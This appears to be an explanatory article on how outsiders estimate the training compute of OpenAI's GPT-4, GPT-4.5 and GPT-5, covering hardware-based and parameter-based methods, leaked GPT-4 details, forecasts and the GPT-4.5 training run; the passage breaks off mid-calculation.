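# OpenAI's training compute from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

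## How training compute is measured and estimated

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. OpenAI does not publish this figure for its main models, so outsiders estimate it. Their estimates are about 2e25 (2 × 10^25) floating-point operations for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 2e26 for GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and 5e25 for GPT-5 (August 2025). By these estimates, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5 used about a quarter as much as GPT-4.5.

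OpenAI has not confirmed the training compute of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. For GPT-4.5, it also withheld the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Much of the estimating is done by Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains *Data on AI Models*, a public database of more than 3,000 models. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI called the exact numbers uncertain but thought GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5.

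The closer two models' compute figures are, the more accurate an estimate must be to rank them. GPT-4.5's figure is ten times GPT-4's and four times GPT-5's, while GPT-5's is only two and a half times GPT-4's. A method that is often wrong by a factor of three can usually show that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-4, but it cannot settle whether GPT-5 used more than GPT-4.

### What the figure counts

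A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chip makers give the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the database's methods, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, to match chip makers' ratings. It counts operations on short, imprecise numbers the same as operations on long, exact ones.

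That last convention matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Developers used to train in the 32-bit format FP32 and later moved to the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reported that training in the 8-bit format FP8 was just emerging. NVIDIA rates its H100, the chip that Meta used for its Llama 3 models, at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Knowing which chips a developer used, but not the number format, therefore leaves a factor-of-two uncertainty in their peak speed.

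Language models read text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer averages about four characters per token in English text. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) uses "post-training" in its usual sense, for all training outside pretraining. This includes practice on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

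Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so a model with 1,000 billion parameters might use 100 billion for each token. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and their number, not the total, determines how much arithmetic the token requires.

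The estimates for the three GPT models refer to the final run, meaning the pretraining and post-training that directly produced the released model. Epoch AI excludes the "derisking runs" a developer does to prepare for it. Research compute includes final runs, experiments and abandoned attempts, so a company can increase it while its final runs shrink. The boundary between the two is less clear when developers train models on text that other models wrote, which is increasingly common. OpenAI used data from smaller models to train GPT-4.5. When a large model writes the training data for a small one, Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

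### Estimating from chips and time

Where the hardware is known, or at least guessable, the calculation is a single product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Developers use the same calculation to report under the European Union's AI Act, which places stricter duties on models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP.

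Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one NVIDIA V100 chip running for a day. Epoch's staff made the informed guesses that training used FP16, in which the V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilization was 30%. The result is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125e12 × 0.3, or 8.1e21 FLOP.

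Utilization is the guess that matters most. Epoch AI's documentation gives 30 to 50% as typical of large training runs, but in its analysis of what developers spend on research, it assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. The two pretraining ranges barely overlap, and using the midpoint of one instead of the other changes an estimate by a factor of 1.6.

Measured utilization varies even more. Meta recorded 38 to 43% while pretraining its largest Llama 3 model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% in pretraining and well below 10% in post-training, where the model generates text token by token, the chips synchronize often and batches are small. *Thomson* (2026), which describes continued training of an existing model, uses 85% for pretraining on long sequences and 56% for one stage of reinforcement learning. Its total is 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given.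 The *EngGPT2* and *Thomson* models are far smaller than OpenAI's flagship models, so their percentages do not carry over directly. They do suggest that a guess about utilization can be off by a factor of two in pretraining and by more in post-training. The post-training error affects the total more as post-training takes a larger share of the run.

Utilization also depends on the number format. When NVIDIA benchmarked the training of a Llama model on 576 H100s, switching from BF16 to FP8 doubled the theoretical peak speed but cut the time per training step only from 17.2 to 11.2 seconds, a speedup of about 1.5. Utilization therefore fell from 56% to 43%. Combining the FP8 peak speed with a BF16 utilization rate overestimates the training compute.

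### Estimating from parameters and tokens

It is also possible to count the operations directly. To process one token, a language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so another 4. Hence the rule:

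training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where the 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for this constant and uses 6 as a baseline. For mixture-of-experts models, only active parameters are counted, as in the table of open models that accompanies *UberWeb* (2026).

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the rule because Meta published its details. The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15e23 FLOP, close to the 3.14e23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

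This close agreement is only limited evidence that the shortcut is accurate, because developers commonly use it for their own totals. Two further checks on the Llama model are more independent. NVIDIA counted the operations layer by layer and got 2.17e16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65e12 per token, which is 9% above the shortcut's 2.43e12. Nearly all of the excess comes from attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. The shortcut omits the part of attention's compute per token that grows with sequence length.

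The other check uses the hardware. Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At the H100's peak BF16 rate, those hours would yield 1.1e26 FLOP, so 3.8e25 FLOP implies an average utilization of about 35%. Meta measured 38 to 43% while the run was going, and its chips did useful training for over 90% of the elapsed time. Multiplying the two gives roughly 34 to 39%, which is consistent with the 35%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and applied Epoch's 30 to 50% utilization range would have estimated between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25 FLOP.

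For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token of an attempt. This includes 2 for the forward pass in which the model writes the attempt, 2 for the forward pass in which a reference copy of the model evaluates it, and the usual 6 for the update. Using this method requires knowing how many tasks the developer set, how many attempts the model made at each and how long the attempts were.

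Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method when it has enough information, because counting requires no assumption about utilization. It lacks that information for OpenAI's recent models, so its figures for GPT-4 and for the cost of GPT-4.5 start from reported or inferred clusters and running times.

### Estimating from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither the hardware nor the design, a model's test scores still give some indication of its training compute, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute above 1e24 FLOP.

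Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its staff fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve of score against compute, to models whose compute is known. They then find the point on the curve that matches the score of a model whose compute is unknown, and read off the compute. They repeat this for every benchmark on which that model has a score and take the median of the estimates. On GPQA Diamond, a score four points higher roughly doubles the implied compute.

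Better algorithms and data let a newer model reach a given score with fewer operations, so a curve fitted to old models will overstate the compute of new ones. Effective compute is the raw number of operations multiplied by this efficiency gain, and benchmark scores follow it more closely than they follow raw compute. Epoch reduces the problem by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because that model came out later than the others and its true compute was probably lower than its scores would imply.

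To test the method, they left out models of known size, one at a time, and estimated the size of each from the rest. They also left out the whole Llama 3 family at once. The last column below is the estimate divided by the true value.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
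| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (family left out) | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

On average the estimates missed by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. This is respectable for a method that uses only test scores, but too coarse for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, since two of the seven misses are larger than the gap between those models. The test is also small, and no model in it exceeds 3.8e25 FLOP, so the method is untested at the scale of GPT-4.5. Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives a benchmark-based estimate of only 6.4e25 for GPT-4.5, about a third of what the hardware evidence suggests.

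Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The extra compute they use when answering raises their scores without adding to the training total, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI therefore lists o1 and its successor o3 as probably above 1e25 FLOP and gives no number for either. GPT-5 also relies on reasoning techniques, so benchmark scores are of little help in estimating its training compute.

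### Confidence labels

The database labels each record to show how far the true value may be from the recorded one. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have represented 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A single label covers compute, parameter count and dataset size and reflects whichever is least certain, so the compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests.

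Epoch AI still rates an estimate Confident if only the utilization is missing, but may lower it to Likely if the number format is missing too. Speculative is for records based almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported quantities. Epoch gives GPT-4 as its example, because the information on both its hardware and the length of its training run comes from secondhand reports. Taken literally, the Speculative label means that GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, a range that includes the central estimates for all three models. Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP uses different labels and puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, tagged "low-precision".

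## GPT-4 and what was expected to follow it, 2022 to 2024

In the four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, people who claimed inside knowledge published many details that the company had kept secret. The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1e25 FLOP, depends on their reports, and most predictions about GPT-5 started from that estimate.

### Two calculations of GPT-4's compute

According to these reports, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100, for 90 to 100 days at about a third of peak speed. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, multiplies these figures for a 90-day run:

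25,000 chips × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 312e12 FLOP/s × 0.33 = 2.0e25 FLOP

A 100-day run comes to 2.2e25. The other calculation counts operations. The reports give 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, so the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives:

6 × 280e9 × 13e12 = 2.2e25 FLOP

GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 blocks, or experts, of about 111 billion each. Each token passes through two experts, which together hold 222 billion parameters, so the other 58 billion or so of the 280 billion must be in parts of the model that every token uses. Using the full 1.8 trillion in the rule would give 1.4e26 FLOP, more than six times too much.

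According to Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), OpenAI had a commercial reason for this design. To write a token, a chip has to load every parameter the token uses from memory. They calculated that even eight H100s could not run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second, the speed they thought a live assistant needed for fast readers. GPT-4 reached human reading speed on older A100s because it does not use most of its parameters for any given token.

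Other reported inputs change the total only modestly. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post, gives GPT-4 roughly 200 billion active parameters, which would lower the total to 1.6e25 FLOP. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) also lists 2 trillion tokens for fine-tuning the version of GPT-4 that reads images. At 280 billion active parameters, those tokens would add 3.4e24 FLOP, or about 15%.

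### Where the figures came from

In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning library PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same" and that people shared such information but didn't want to say it aloud. OpenAI did not comment on Hotz's claim. On 10 July, Patel and Wong published a much fuller account at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, and credited it only to "many sources". The Decoder reported that details of the account, which was for paying subscribers, were on Twitter and Pastebin within a day.

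Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree about the number of experts, but their parameter totals nearly match, at 1.76 trillion (8 × 220 billion) and 1.78 trillion (16 × 111 billion). The match gives the total some support, although Chintala's reply suggests that both could have heard the same rumour. Patel and Wong also write that SemiAnalysis had outlined GPT-4's architecture in January 2023, before the release, so the firm probably had its own sources. Hotz's claim does not cover the token count, the number of chips or the length of the run, so both calculations depend on the SemiAnalysis account for those figures.

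The two calculations are probably not independent even within that account. The leaked text gives a utilization of 32 to 36%. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.7e25 FLOP in 100 days and 6.1e25 in 90 days. Dividing the 2.18e25 from the token count by these figures gives 32% and 36%, matching the leaked range. So someone very likely worked out the utilization from the token count instead of measuring it. If so, multiplying chips, days and utilization just reproduces the estimate from the token count. The reported training cost of $63 million has the same problem. The leaked text assumes a price of $1 per A100-hour, at which $63 million buys 25,000 chips for 105 days.

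The hardware reports still limit how large the run could have been. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, from January 2023, put the upper limit on A100 utilization in language-model training at about 60%. At that rate, 25,000 chips could have performed 4e25 FLOP in 100 days. At 15%, the low end of what Epoch AI has assumed for pretraining, they would have performed 9e24 FLOP in 90 days. If the reported chip count and duration are right, GPT-4's training compute was between 9e24 and 4e25 FLOP, whatever the token count. Utilization of about a third is plausible. The leaked text attributes part of the shortfall from peak speed to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

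A comparison by Inflection, an AI start-up, suggests a similar size. The company reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, and it had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for the earlier Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5e25 FLOP or more. This is weak confirmation, because Inflection may have taken its GPT-4 figure from the same leak.

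Epoch's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 also rests on secondhand reports, so its agreement with the leak is not further evidence for the leaked figure. Matching estimates from sources that cite Epoch aren't further evidence either.

### What a GPT number meant

By 2025 many outsiders took a whole-number step in OpenAI's GPT versions to mean about 100 times more training compute, and a half step to mean about 10 times more. In a video about training GPT-4.5, a member of OpenAI's staff said the company had treated "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment", according to notes by Lockwood. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) lists the speakers as chief executive Sam Altman and three technical staff, Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam.

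Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the ".5" in GPT-4.5's name on the day the model came out, in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn't Dead*. He compared the new model to the move from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and spoke of an order of magnitude in compute "and in efficiency improvements", which leaves it unclear whether the factor of ten is raw compute alone. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*).

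The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 roughly fits the rule. GPT-3 took 3.1e23 FLOP and GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1e25, 67 times as much. Patel and Wong reported that OpenAI had aimed for 100 times, and the GPT-4 estimate is uncertain enough that OpenAI may have reached that target.

The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is harder to check because OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training compute. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 10 billion tokens at four characters each. One pass through that text would take 6 × 1.5e9 × 1e10 = 9e19 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3,500 times that, so the increase was 100-fold only if OpenAI went through the text about 35 times, and it did not disclose the number of passes. Epoch AI nevertheless puts OpenAI's historical increase in training compute at around 100 times per whole version number.

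OpenAI kept the 4 in the names of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the models it released between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which also fits the rule. From benchmark scores, Epoch AI estimated that training took 2.2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8e25 for GPT-4o. Even if those estimates are off by a factor of two, neither model used close to ten times GPT-4's training compute.

The rule may never have been binding. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was likely meant to be GPT-5. If so, OpenAI was willing to give a whole number to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, and chose the half number only after seeing the result. Chen's explanation and the video both date from 2025, when OpenAI had reason to explain why its largest model was not GPT-5. The 100-fold aim that Patel and Wong reported in 2023 is better evidence of a plan, but it concerns only one step.

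### How fast the largest training runs were growing

Forecasters could also extrapolate from the whole industry. In May 2024, Epoch AI calculated growth rates from 333 estimates of training compute for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in its 2022 study. A model counted as notable if it had a paper with over 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognized benchmark, or had historical importance or significant use. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, which assumes that compute grows by a constant factor each year. To get confidence intervals, it refitted the line to many random resamples of the data.

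| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Models among the ten largest at release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Models among the ten largest at release | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Language models among the ten largest at release | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
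| OpenAI's main GPT models only | five models | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x |

Epoch summarized these rates as 4 to 5 times a year and recommended that range as a baseline for forecasts. The rate since 2018 is 4.2x without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games, and 3.3x with them. Epoch also found a faster rate of 9.5x for notable language models since 2017, which it attributed to these models starting small and catching up with the largest AI systems around 2020.

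The last row of the table is the closest to OpenAI's numbering but also the least reliable. Epoch called this trend "incredibly noisy" because it has only five data points, and thought a curve that slows over time would fit them better.

To test the 4 to 5x range, Epoch started from GPT-3 in May 2020 and projected forward to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of 4x a year gave 1e25 FLOP for the largest model at that date, and 5x gave 3e25. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between them. This is a check on past data, since Epoch already had the GPT-4 estimate and had included GPT-4 among the models it fitted.

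Epoch AI's later figures are close to the 2024 ones. By September 2025 it put growth in training compute for notable models since 2010 at 4.4x a year. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), which means a doubling every 5.2 months. That rate is measured on the five largest models instead of the ten largest.

At these rates, the 100-fold increase in compute associated with a new whole GPT number would take 2.9 years at 5x a year or 3.3 years at 4x. If OpenAI had kept to both the trend and the naming rule after GPT-4, it would have released GPT-4.5 in the second half of 2024 and GPT-5 in the first half of 2026. It released GPT-4.5 a few months later than projected and GPT-5 well before its projected date.

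### Predictions for GPT-5

Forecasters had a mixed record on GPT-4's training compute. *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was open from January 2022 to October 2023, so some forecasters may have seen the leaks. The median forecast was 1.3e25 FLOP, with the middle half between 4.9e24 and 2.9e25, and the question resolved at 2.1e25. Barnett (2022) posed a similar Metaculus question in November 2022, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, and the median forecast was only about 4e24 FLOP. That question resolved as ambiguous in January 2025, over a year after the first had resolved at 2.1e25.

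According to Epoch AI, some people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, which would have given OpenAI eight months after GPT-4 to increase its training compute 100-fold. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 4x a year would have reached 6e26 FLOP by then, and growth of 5x a year would have reached 1e27. The noisy 10.9x annual rate for GPT models alone would have reached more than 6e27.

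Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* is a question on a prediction market where users bet play money. In June 2025, two months before the release, its prices implied these probabilities:

| GPT-5 training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 5e25 | 1.1% |
| 5e25 to 1.5e26 | 10% |
| 1.5e26 to 4.5e26 | 28% |
| 4.5e26 to 1.4e27 | 31% |
| 1.4e27 to 4e27 | 22% |
| Above 4e27 | 7% |

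The median was therefore around 7e26. The market had only 17 traders, so it reflects the views of a few interested people, not a precise consensus. One trader started from Epoch's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released in February 2025. Assuming that frontier compute doubled every five months and that GPT-5 would follow Grok 3 by four to seven months, the trader arrived at about 1e27. Under the market's rules, the answer is OpenAI's own figure or, if there is none, the first credible estimate in a named database. An estimate exactly on a boundary counts toward the higher range, so Epoch's later estimate of 5e25 would fall in the range that traders gave 10%.

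The naming rule implied that GPT-5 would use a hundred times GPT-4's compute, or about 2e27 FLOP. Early in 2025, one forecaster checked whether OpenAI would have enough chips for that. He estimated that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could train a model of about 3e26 FLOP, which suited GPT-4.5. OpenAI's planned site in Abilene, Texas, might hold 200,000 to 300,000 newer chips, each about 2.5 times as fast. Scaling up from the H100 cluster gives 1.5e27 to 2.3e27 FLOP for that site. The newer chips would start arriving in quantity only in early 2025, and pretraining and post-training would take about five more months, so he expected GPT-5 in late 2025 at the earliest. He said an earlier release might mean OpenAI had changed its naming convention.

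In February 2025 Altman announced that GPT-5 would be a system that combined much of OpenAI's technology, including its reasoning model o3. Some readers concluded that GPT-5 would not be a model 100 times the size of GPT-4. One forecaster thought the announcement fit either reading, because a very large model could also use o3 as a tool. That month Chen also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI now had two ways to scale, larger pretraining and reasoning, and that GPT-5 could combine them.

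Other forecasters expected GPT-5 to be very large but the models after it to grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the largest source of compute growth since 2018 has probably been the number of chips in each cluster, and more chips need more electricity. In a 2024 estimate, an A100 needed about 1 kilowatt, including cooling and other overhead, so GPT-4's 15,000 to 25,000 chips needed 15 to 25 megawatts. A GPT-5 with ten times as many chips as the high end of that range would need 250 megawatts, when the largest data center drew about 150. A GPT-6 with another tenfold increase would need 2.5 gigawatts. If a site of that size took four years to prepare, the number of chips in a run could grow only about 1.8x a year. With an assumed 1.3x a year from better chips, raw compute would grow about 2.3x a year, half the established rate.

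The person who made this argument gave it only a 33% chance of being right. Its weakest assumption was that a training run has to fit in one data center. Critics pointed out that Google had already trained a Gemini model across several. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, as Tootoonchian said in the video Lockwood transcribed. Construction has also been faster than assumed. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

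Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI needed for GPT-4. Seventy such runs total 1.5e27 FLOP, close to what the naming rule implied for GPT-5. Lee expected another Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. That would be a tenfold increase in about two years, whereas the 2024 argument had allowed four years.

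## How large the GPT-4.5 training run was

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. Staff called the model Orion during development (Fortune, 2025). The fullest public account of the run is an April 2025 video of Altman talking with three of the people who built the model. They gave no totals, but their remarks help date the run and explain why the chips ran well below full speed for part of it.

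### Preparation

OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before the video, around the time of GPT-4's release, because it knew a large new cluster was coming. One speaker said staff spent about a year on the project before starting the training run, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations. That puts the start of training in spring 2024. SemiAnalysis also wrote in mid-2024 that OpenAI had only recently begun training its next tier of model. Until then, OpenAI had mostly used its new chips for smaller models that were cheap to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

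Staff spent much of the preparatory year on derisking runs, some of them "very large", as Lockwood quotes from the video. According to *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted write-up of the discussion, the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which they knew to be stable. They added new elements one at a time and checked after each whether the gain held up as they increased the scale. Some changes that help a small model are useless or harmful in a large one, and OpenAI wanted to find those before it committed a whole cluster for months.

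Six to nine months before the launch, the team also ran a large trial to test whether the model's design suited the hardware. The model's designers and the people running the machines worked on this together, for instance by choosing the shapes of the matrix operations to fit the chips. All of these trials count as research compute, so OpenAI used more compute on GPT-4.5 than any figure for the final run includes.

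The new model also needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team therefore had to train across several clusters and change how it managed the training state (the parameters and other values that training updates at every step). A cluster here could be a separate site or one building on a larger campus, which affects estimates of the chip count.

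### Failures during the run

OpenAI started the run with unsolved problems. The speakers described this as normal, because waiting until everything worked would have delayed the launch too long. The new generation of hardware failed often at first, but much less often as the team came to understand it.

Larger clusters have more frequent failures even if each part is as reliable as before. If a chip failed on average once every five years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every four hours, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes. In ordinary large-scale training the chips work in step, so one failure can stop all of them. According to Hamamoto, Tootoonchian said his team saw types of failure that the hardware vendors had never seen. Tootoonchian also thought GPT-4.5 was at the limit of what OpenAI's training software could keep running.

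Training was slow at first. Tootoonchian recalled that the estimated time to completion on the team's status tracker kept moving, "from, let's say, two years to something tangible". Some changes staff made during the run sped it up more than they had expected. Tootoonchian's two-year figure was loose, but if the early pace did imply two years and the run took four or five months, the chips must have done useful work several times faster later in the run than at the start.

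One fault took a long time to find. It crashed the run only about once every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to ignore. When the team listed possible causes and voted on the most likely, the real one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding up numbers. OpenAI mostly used its own fast routines, written in a language called Triton, but used PyTorch's versions for a few operations that hardly affected speed. For certain patterns of data, torch.sum ran code that most users never reach, and read or wrote the wrong part of the computer's memory. Fixing one line of code also removed several other bugs with apparently unrelated symptoms.

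These problems affect outside estimates mainly through utilization, because crashes, restarts and slow early weeks use chip-hours without adding useful operations. The utilization figures that developers report for a run that is going well may therefore be too high for an estimate that multiplies chips by days.

### Restarts and delays

Before GPT-4.5's release, the press reported that OpenAI had to stop and restart the training run more than once. Kantrowitz asked Mark Chen about this on the day the model came out. Chen said that OpenAI treats all its large models as experiments, and that staff often stop a run, check what is happening and restart it, as they had with GPT-4 and the o-series of reasoning models.

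His answer neither confirms nor denies the reports, and it doesn't make clear what "restart" means. If staff paused the run and resumed it from a saved copy, all the compute used before the pause still counts toward the final run, but the run took more calendar days than its compute would suggest. If they abandoned an attempt and began again with new parameters, the compute used on that attempt counts as research compute. In both cases, an outsider who knows only the start and end dates would overestimate the final run's compute.

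Chen also said the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was long because OpenAI had put much of its effort into reasoning models. The run itself probably accounts for only part of the gap. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, noted that GPT-4.5's knowledge cutoff was in 2023 and inferred that training had finished long before the release. The cutoff is weak evidence for that, since OpenAI could have kept training after it stopped collecting data.

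### Compute from chips and days

Epoch AI has published estimates of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of the chips. For each, it gave a range that it thinks has a 10% chance of being too high and a 10% chance of being too low.

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size (H100 chips) | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of run (days) | 90 | 165 |
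| Cloud price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The cluster sizes come from Epoch's analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from one third-party estimate. Microsoft owned the data centers that OpenAI used in 2024. Epoch thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, which would make it 93 to 152 days long. Its estimate of the length allows a little extra on either side.

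The Goodyear site is a plausible location, but nobody has confirmed it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, lists OpenAI only as a likely user. By then the site had the computing power of about 205,000 H100s, but that doesn't show how large it was in 2024. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft finished the first H100 building in 2023 and added H200s, which have more memory but the same peak speed, in a separate facility in 2024. One outside claim puts about 100,000 H100s in three buildings, with about 32,000 in one of them. If that is right, Epoch's low value is slightly more than the number of H100s in that one building, its high value matches the total for all three, and the "several clusters" may have been neighbouring buildings.

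A cluster of 100,000 chips was possible at that time. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported in September that the leading clusters had reached that size during the year. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* He thought it would be irresponsible for the company to use half of its chips on one run for three months, since it needed them for experiments and for serving users. A run on 100,000 chips would have used a fifth of that stock, or a larger share of the smaller stock OpenAI had in mid-2024.

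Epoch used its inputs to estimate dollars and not FLOP, because it had better evidence on the chips and dates than on the compute itself. Converting them to FLOP requires a utilization rate. With the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the BF16 format and 35% utilization, which is what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run implies, the low and high values give:

40,000 chips × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.35 = 1.1e26 FLOP

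100,000 chips × 165 × 86,400 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.35 = 4.9e26 FLOP

This range is about 5 to 23 times GPT-4.

The range of 1.1e26 to 4.9e26 FLOP is wider than Epoch's inputs justify. Epoch gave a 10% chance that the cluster had fewer than 40,000 chips and a 10% chance that the run lasted less than 90 days. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is only 1%, and the same applies to the high values. The chance of a total below 1.1e26 is therefore well under 10%, as is the chance of one above 4.9e26.

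A fairer range comes from combining the spreads instead of the extremes. The high cluster size is 2.5 times the low one, and the longest run is 1.83 times the shortest. Multiplying these ratios gives 4.6, which is the spread between the two totals above. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

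√((ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.83)²) = 1.10, and e^1.10 = 3.0

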